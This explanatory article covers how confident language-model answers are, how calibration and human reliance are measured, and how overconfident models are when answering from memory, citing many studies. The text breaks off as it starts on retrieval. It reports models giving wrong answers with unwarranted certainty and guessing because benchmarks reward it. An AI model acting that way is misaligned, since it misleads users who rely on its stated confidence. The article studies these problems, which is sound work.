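# Confident AI answers, human reliance, and whether more sources improve accuracy

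## What do confidence, calibration and reliance mean, and how are they measured?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI search summaries, writes text by predicting it piece by piece from patterns in its training data. Researchers call it closed-book answering when the model relies on that training alone. Many products now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. Everything the model receives, including the question, the documents and any earlier conversation, is called its context. The documents should make the answer more accurate, but they may also change how sure it sounds. The reader must then decide how far to trust the answer, often knowing nothing else about the subject. Two groups of researchers study this and use different vocabularies. Machine-learning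 researchers measure how well a model's confidence matches its results, while psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers measure what people do with the answers.

When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its results page, answered 1987. The correct year was 1986, as Search Engine Land reported from an investigation by The New York Times. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the summary's links included a travel blog with inexact information about the opening and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. AI Overviews can also make such errors when the source is correct. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame for which Google found the right website,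 which listed Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still claimed that there was no record of his induction.

The museum answer involves three quantities. The first is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. The Times published the museum error alongside an analysis by Oumi, an AI startup, which ran 4,326 searches from a benchmark of factual questions and found 91% of the answers correct in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. These percentages depend on how the answers were graded. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports Google's objection that the benchmark contains incorrect information, and adds that companies like Oumi grade answers with AI systems, which can also make mistakes.

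Expressed confidence is how sure the model appears, either from a stated percentage or from its wording. Reliance is what the reader then does with the answer, such as repeating it to a friend or clicking through to check it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is an action, from trust, which is a state of mind. Somebody short of time may rely on a system they do not much trust. A model with 91% accuracy can express any level of confidence, and readers can rely on it heavily or hardly at all. Most of the trouble comes from treating accuracy, confidence or reliance as a stand-in for one of the others.

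### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The oldest reading comes straight from the model's arithmetic. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a question and context $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

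An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below one, so longer answers get lower scores. To adjust for length, researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72 and a length-adjusted score of about 0.85. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that exists without anyone having to elicit or interpret it. But it measures the probability of a particular string of words, so "1986", "in 1986" and "the year was 1986" split the probability between them even though they make the same claim.

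Agreement among repeated samples gets round part of that problem. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a researcher can put the same question ten times and count. If seven answers give 1987 and three give 1986, the confidence in 1987 is 0.7. A related summary is the entropy of the answers,

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x),$$

which is zero when every sample agrees and grows as they scatter (here it is 0.61 in natural logarithms, close to the 0.69 of an even split). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refinement, semantic entropy, which first groups together the samples that imply one another and only then computes the spread, so that a change of phrasing no longer counts as doubt. Agreement has a weakness of its own, since consistency does not guarantee correctness. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025)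 mentions one remedy, which is to compare answers from different models, because different models often err differently. With documents in the context the weakness is easy to picture: ten runs over the same misleading page may well return the same wrong year ten times.

The remaining reading is the one a user sees, and only this one is expressed confidence in the sense above. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, or they can look at its wording, hedges such as "probably", and refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues note that readers take a statement without any marker of doubt as a confident assertion, so an answer of just "1987" expresses high confidence whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

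These readings can disagree because one measures how likely a wording is, another measures how stable an answer is, and the third is further text that the model has learned to write. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from the model's learned distribution and do not depend on its skill at describing its own uncertainty. In support of this, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, while the entropy of their token probabilities separates right from wrong substantially better. But developers usually finish training a chat model by using people's ratings to steer its answers, and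 this can distort the token probabilities. For such models, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asking for a number can yield better calibration than the raw probabilities do.

Part of this conflict comes from how confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested each of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated percentage and the correctness grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. They scored each confidence measure by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC (defined below), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the original prompt,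 which had asked for a best guess and a probability. Stated confidence scored 0.702 in both cases, so it did better than token probability in the first and worse in the second. The mean token probability also rose, from 0.149 to 0.732. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same kind of shift.

The term "token probability" has more than one meaning. Kim and Kang apply it to the tokens of the answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to the tokens of the confidence rating. The model rates its confidence with a digit from 0 to 9, and the score averages the midpoints of those ten steps, weighted by the probability of each digit. A model that puts 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on the digit 8 gets 0.91, regardless of how probable the tokens of its answer were. Any claim that one confidence measure is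 better than another therefore needs to include how each was computed.

### Calibration and the scores that measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One wrong answer given with 90% confidence is no evidence against calibration, because one in ten such answers should be wrong. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it in people by asking them yes-or-no questions and how likely they were to be right on each. Participants' average confidence was 70% and their accuracy was 66%, so they were overconfident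 by four percentage points.

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. If 42 answers in the first group and 22 in the second are right, its accuracy is 64%. Its mean confidence is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100, or 78%, so it is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each, weighted by size:

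$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the high-confidence group, stated confidence is 90% but accuracy is 70%. In the other group, stated confidence is 60% and accuracy is 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. It equals the overall overconfidence here only because both groups are overconfident. If 28 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, that group would have been underconfident by 10 points. Overall overconfidence would then drop to 8 points because the two gaps would partly cancel, while the ECE would rise to 0.16 because it averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction.

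The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The example comes to (42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.25. More than half of that total comes from the 18 wrong answers at 90%, because squaring gives more weight to confident errors. A model that stated 50% for every answer would also score exactly 0.25, so the confidence figures in the example are no better than that by the Brier score. The score falls when the questions get easier, when the confidence levels fit the results better, and when the confidence levels differ more between right and wrong answers, but it does not show which of these has happened.

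AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name inherited from radar) isolates the sorting. It is the chance that a right answer picked at random carries higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with a tie counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Pairing each of the 64 right answers with each of the 36 wrong ones gives 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 18 = 756 pairs, the two tie in 1,152, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 396. Counting each tie as half gives (756 + 576) / 2,304, or about 0.58, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

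The scores come apart when different confidence figures go with the same 100 answers, 64 of them right:

| Confidence given | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 (the example) | 78% | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| The same two groups, relabelled 70% and 55% | 64% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |
| 64% on every answer | 64% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 98% | 0.34 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

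Relabelling the two groups with their true success rates removes the calibration error but does not change how well the confidence figures sort right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 64% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a reader tell the 36 wrong answers from the rest. It still gets a better Brier score than the model in the example, because its constant figure is not misleading. The model in the last row sorts its answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Software with the right cutoff could discard every error, but a person who reads "95% sure" beside a false statement is unlikely to take it as a warning.

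Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors, and attribute the difference to calibration. But calibration alone doesn't enable a model to flag errors. By their own definition, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores can't show which answers are wrong. They also rate AUROC as less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence matches accuracy. That objection is fair for a reader who takes "90%" at face value. But if a reader has time to check only two of ten answers, it matters more that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, which is what AUROC measures.

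Their claims about the limits of ECE are better supported. A model can reduce its ECE to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and the value also depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. Binning seems to be the smaller problem. When Kim and Kang switched between methods of estimating ECE, their comparison of stated and token confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer shifted it by 0.287.

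Each of these scores requires a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for every answer. This works for a question whose answer is a year, but it works poorly for a page of prose, where nine statements may be true and the tenth false. Researchers have not settled what "the answer" or "its confidence" should mean for a text like that. Even where the scores do apply, developers seldom publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

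### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain when it is uncertain, for instance by writing "I don't know". Evaluating a model that abstains requires two measures instead of a single accuracy figure. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

Suppose the model in the example abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%. It answers 60 questions and gets 42 right, so coverage falls from 100% to 60% and selective accuracy rises from 64% to 70%. This is a poor trade-off because the model withholds 22 right answers to avoid 18 errors. The low AUROC implied this, since abstaining removes errors efficiently only when confidence separates them from right answers. The accuracy-rejection curve plots selective accuracy against the share of questions refused, for every possible threshold. Kim and Kang report a related single-number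 measure, AURC, which is the average error rate as answers are added from most to least confident.

Whether it is worth answering fewer questions to make fewer errors depends on how much harm an error does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. If a right answer earned one point, an abstention none, and an error lost two, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. The 60 confident answers in the example would then earn 42 − 36 = 6 points, and the other 40 would lose 14. The model would therefore score higher by abstaining on those 40, even though its abilities have not changed.

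A model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or has several valid answers, or because the model lacks knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention in the first case and more retrieval or training in the second. A system that uses documents must also handle cases where the supplied text lacks sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer to the question.

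When a model abstains, the failure is visible because the user knows they have no answer and can look elsewhere. An obvious mistake is also a visible failure. A wrong answer that the user accepts is a hidden failure, so whether an error is hidden depends on the user as much as on the model.

### What the reader does with the answer

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept it or reject it, which gives four outcomes:

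| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (a hidden failure) | Appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to overlook when a study reports only how often people followed the AI.

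Two readers might each accept 80 of the same 100 answers, of which 64 are right and 36 are wrong. The first accepts 51 right answers and 29 wrong ones, about four fifths of each, as would be expected if she accepted answers at random. Her over-reliance rate is 81% and her under-reliance rate is 20%. The second accepts 62 right answers and 18 wrong ones, for rates of 50% and 3%. Their acceptance rates are identical, but only the second reader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory offers a formal way to separate that ability from a general tendency to accept answers.

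Many studies nonetheless report measures that don't account for whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Eight of them also reported the agreement fraction, which is how often the user's decision matches the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often users change their first decision after seeing the advice. A third measure, the weight of advice, applies to numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moves toward the AI's figure, divided by the distance between that figure and the person's first estimate. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. All three measures describe how people's answers matched the advice or changed after it, but judging whether people were wise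 to follow it also requires the correct answer.

Acceptance is also ambiguous because a reader who already believed that the museum opened in 1987 may agree with an AI answer of 1987 without having relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. It keeps four others: a person whose first answer was right can keep or change it after wrong advice, and a person whose first answer was wrong can keep or change it after right advice. Researchers use these cases to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer after wrong advice.

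To compute them, an experimenter must collect a participant's answer before showing the AI's, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did so. This design is clean but differs from ordinary use. Someone who looks up the year a museum opened usually has no year in mind, and having to give one first may well change how they treat the AI's answer. Of the 22 studies, 20 used laypeople and seven used a simulated AI.

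These measures are even harder to apply to conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the measures were developed around systems that output a single label, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", which a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot's reply may be partly right. A user may adopt its argument but reject its recommendation, or absorb its framing over several turns without accepting anything in particular. The researchers propose tracking how much of the text people keep, whether they click on sources, and whether they reach their goal. For factual questions, the older four-way table still works well enough, as long as somebody knows the right answer.

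### Why accepting everything can be sensible

Over-reliance rates can mislead when the AI is very accurate, even if all four outcomes are counted perfectly. Suppose an AI answers 97 of 100 questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer makes 3 errors and has an over-reliance rate of 100%. A more careful user corrects two of the three wrong answers but also replaces five right answers with wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is only 33%, but she makes 6 errors. A person who wants to be right should accept an answer whenever it is more likely to be correct than their own alternative. For someone who knows little about the subject, that may mean accepting every answer. Checking also takes effort, which is another reason to accept answers when little is at stake.

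Raees and Papangelis take the stricter view that a user who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately, even if the results are good. This is a reasonable objection, because such a user has no protection when the system fails. But meeting their standard takes the ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which the user may not have.

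Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to keep the two concerns apart. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final choice $a$ follows the AI in cases where the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$ differs from the person's own, $y^{H}$:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}].$$

They compare this with the level that an ideal decision-maker would choose after seeing the case and both recommendations and knowing how likely each is to be right. For an AI that is nearly always the better judge, the ideal level is close to 100%. The shortfall in results has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions, even at the right overall rate.

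Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They found that always following the AI would have done better than participants did in every condition, and that ideal use of both judgements would have improved on this only marginally. Participants who overrode the AI in that setting usually made their results worse, but the standard definition would still have counted every AI error they accepted as over-reliance. An experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from an American law-school admission test, kept the AI's accuracy close to that of the participants. People there did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, meaning that they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

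## How closely does a model's confidence track its accuracy when it answers from memory?

In closed-book tests, where models answer from memory, their confidence is usually too high. It also varies much less than their accuracy does, both from model to model and from question to question. Any effect that documents have on confidence is in addition to this baseline.

Sun and colleagues tested this with questions the models were unlikely to have seen answered in training. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and used a logic program to derive new ones. For example, if Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is located in Japan, then Murakami is located in Japan. Other rules negated a fact, reversed it, or chained several steps together. The researchers checked the relations by hand, kept 476, and had GPT-4o turn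 the results into 10,000 questions beginning "Is it true that". A model therefore had to combine facts it remembered, which is harder than repeating one.

Each model was prompted to reason step by step, choose yes or no even if unsure, and then estimate the probability that its answer was correct. All five models came out before 2025, so the results are now dated.

| Model | Right answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Estimated accuracy at 100% confidence | Fall in accuracy per 10-point fall in confidence |
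|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 43% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 80% | 26 |
| GPT o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 86% | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 | 83% | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 | 65% | 7 |

Accuracy ranges from 35% to 73%, but four of the five models state almost the same average confidence. GPT-3.5's result is odd because random guessing would get about half of these questions right. Either its answers leaned systematically one way or some of the questions were flawed, so I would not draw much from its 59-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

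Overall, people judged their own accuracy far better than the models did. Sun and colleagues gave participants questions from a subset of 2,000, under a payment rule that made it most profitable to report their true confidence. On that subset, GPT o1 was right 81% of the time at 96% confidence, and GPT-4o 68% of the time at 94%. The participants were about as accurate as GPT-4o but overconfident by only four points. When they said they were 100% sure, however, they were right 81% of the time, about as often as two of the stronger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, at the same confidence.

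As stated confidence falls, GPT-4o's accuracy drops faster than people's. When GPT-4o's confidence drops from 100% to 90%, its estimated accuracy drops from 80% to 54%, and its overconfidence grows from 20 points to 36. People's accuracy falls by only about 5 points for each 10-point fall in confidence, and when they call an answer a coin toss, they are right 54% of the time. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of those who know least to overrate themselves most. The narrow range of GPT-4o's confidence figures could also explain the pattern more simply. They had a standard deviation of about 5 points around a mean of 94%, so a small drop in confidence has to correspond to a large loss of accuracy.

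### Easy questions and hard ones

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on the test. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, two of which included a passage to read. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, where they averaged 59% right, and mostly underconfident on school-level science questions.

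Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so researchers built LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, and it estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A noisy confidence signal that responds only partly to difficulty would be enough to explain it, because confidence would then be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. For example, a model whose confidence is always 85% is underconfident by 10 points on a test where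 it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 25 points on one where it gets 60% right.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence of the three models they tested varied even less with question difficulty than people's does. Claude 3 Sonnet got 90% of high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2 percentage points. On expert-level physics it got 29% right, with an ECE of 56 points, which implies that its confidence had barely changed. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures came from an experiment published in 2008 whose questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain. In a more direct test, the models claimed more confidence when told to answer as an expert and less when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed. A model's stated confidence can evidently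 depend on the role it is given as well as on its chance of being right.

### Showing the model other answers

People become less overconfident when they stop to consider how they might be wrong. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tried something similar on nine models by setting three plausible wrong answers beside the right one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong answers and also graded the responses. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and deliberately hard factual questions, the change was dramatic:

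| Model | Accuracy, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, no options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

The alternatives improved calibration mostly by making the questions easier. With four options, blind guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, and a model may recognise an answer that it could not have produced. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 39 points and its ECE fell by 43. If the model was overconfident throughout, only about 4 points of the fall in ECE can have come from lower confidence. The same subtraction gives 3 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama 3.1.

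With four answer options on TriviaQA, an easier set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96% and its ECE rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but the model may instead have been underconfident, since ECE counts gaps in both directions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined or evaded 8% of the questions without options and 0.02% with them. A person looking up a fact has no list guaranteed to contain the right answer, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of seeing several candidate answers from a search engine.

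Xu and colleagues got a bigger change in confidence by asking for it separately. In one prompt the model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them, and in another it answered them. On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 87% when it answered and rated itself together, with 31% right. Asked separately, it expected to get 25% right and got 36%. These figures need some care, because the paper also reports an ECE of 6 points for the second case, and ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between those two averages. Across nine sets of science questions the paper's individual results show GPT-4o's average ECE falling from 23 points to 13. (The published averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to have changed places, which makes GPT-4o's gain look larger.)

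With the method, Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE on college biology, an easy set for it, rose from 4 points to 17. Readers also can't use an estimate that covers ten questions to identify which of the ten answers to doubt.

### Information the stated figure leaves out

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model was guessing, but someone who asked only once would have seen a plain date with no sign of doubt.

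The scatter shows that a model can contain usable evidence about its own reliability even when its wording conveys none. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this paper and other work from the same year showed that models could express calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. Kalai and colleagues cite the Kadavath paper for evidence that a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, helps predict whether the answer is true.

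Later work suggests that the information gets lost between a model's internal signals and the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes Miao and Ungar's (2026) finding that models encode calibration and stated confidence in perpendicular directions of their internal activity, so one can change without the other. The same paper mentions research that traced circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers.

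Even the inflated percentages contain some of this information. In Sun and colleagues' data, all five models were right more often when they claimed more confidence. In LifeEval, the stated probabilities rose and fell with the true ones, more closely in models that reason at length before answering. Developers could use this to rescale the figures, much as relabelling the two groups in the earlier example removed their calibration error. But the rescaling would have to suit the questions, because one fitted to easy trivia would leave a model overconfident on hard questions. This is difficult to ensure when users' questions aren't labelled by difficulty.

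### Why training produces confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace wrong answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. The researchers prove that this would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task: given an even mix of valid statements and random errors, say which are which. Any language model can serve as the sorter, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements. Then

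$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that cutoff.

Birthdays illustrate this because no pattern links a name to a date. For a person whose birthday the training text never gives, the model can't tell the true date from 364 false ones. Its sorting error approaches one half, and the bound then pushes its rate of wrong statements towards one. A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" every time, but that would make $\delta$ large, and pretraining reduces $\delta$. By a related result, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

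This explains why models make errors, but not why they are overconfident, since a calibrated model can also make errors. The overconfidence seems to arise later in training. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred outputs.

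They attribute what goes wrong there to how tests are scored, since a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. Search does not change the incentive, because a model can still gain points by guessing when a search finds nothing.

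Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The paper lists the 75% penalty as 2 points, which does not fit its formula. The two-point penalty in the earlier example corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

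In Chhikara's SimpleQA results, the ranking of models depends on the scoring. GPT-4o-mini got 8.5% right and abstained on 6.8%, while Gemma 2 9B got 5.5% right and abstained on 33.3%. Ordinary scoring ranks GPT-4o-mini above Gemma. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-4o-mini would score about −246 per 100 questions and Gemma about −178. GPT-4o would score −136, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0, higher than all three. The models were not told of any such penalty, and Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state it so that a model can adjust.

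The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess, add that it was 30% sure, and lose nothing on an accuracy benchmark, which ignores the percentage. Something else must favour the confident tone, possibly the human ratings that developers use to steer chat models. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer answers that express confidence, training on their ratings may teach models to express more of it. This is plausible, but neither they nor Kalai and colleagues measured what raters prefer.

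### Newer models

Published calibration figures for 2026 models are scarce. In the broadest comparison, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without being there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

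A model's Brier score improves when it gets more answers right, so the fourth column below gives the score each model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. That score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
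| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

By the Brier score, Anthropic's and Google's largest models improved with each release, and by more than their accuracy alone would explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence figures were no more useful than giving the same figure for every answer, while its successor's were clearly more useful. ECE improved less steadily. It got slightly worse between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 before halving, and Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than GPT-5, which came out in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model of the newer generation, was the worst of the 15 models. Nearly all its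 confidence figures were either near 25% or above 80%, and they were less useful to its users than a constant figure would have been.

The test has weaknesses. The better models gave 25% confidence on the supposedly unknowable questions but were right far more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. The human comparison used only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105. Many of the questions also test calculation more than memory, so a low score here does not guarantee good calibration on questions such as when a museum opened.

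*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still had a large gap between confidence and accuracy, though the paper tested AI agents answering from evidence rather than from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at 90% confidence or more, and in the easier condition those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 83% accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition.

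The gap was far wider on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received by forecasting 10% for every conjecture.

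## What do retrieved documents do to a model's accuracy and confidence?

Documents that contain the answer make a model much more accurate and usually more confident. False documents can lead it to give a wrong answer with the same confidence. The effect is harder to predict when the documents cover the right subject but don't contain the answer. Some models then guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer, while others decline questions they could have answered without the documents. The instructions given with the documents account for part of this difference.

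### How a system finds documents and uses them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) begins before anyone asks a question. Software cuts a collection of documents into passages, and an embedding model, usually a small neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a list of the same kind and scores each passage by cosine similarity,

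$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}},$$

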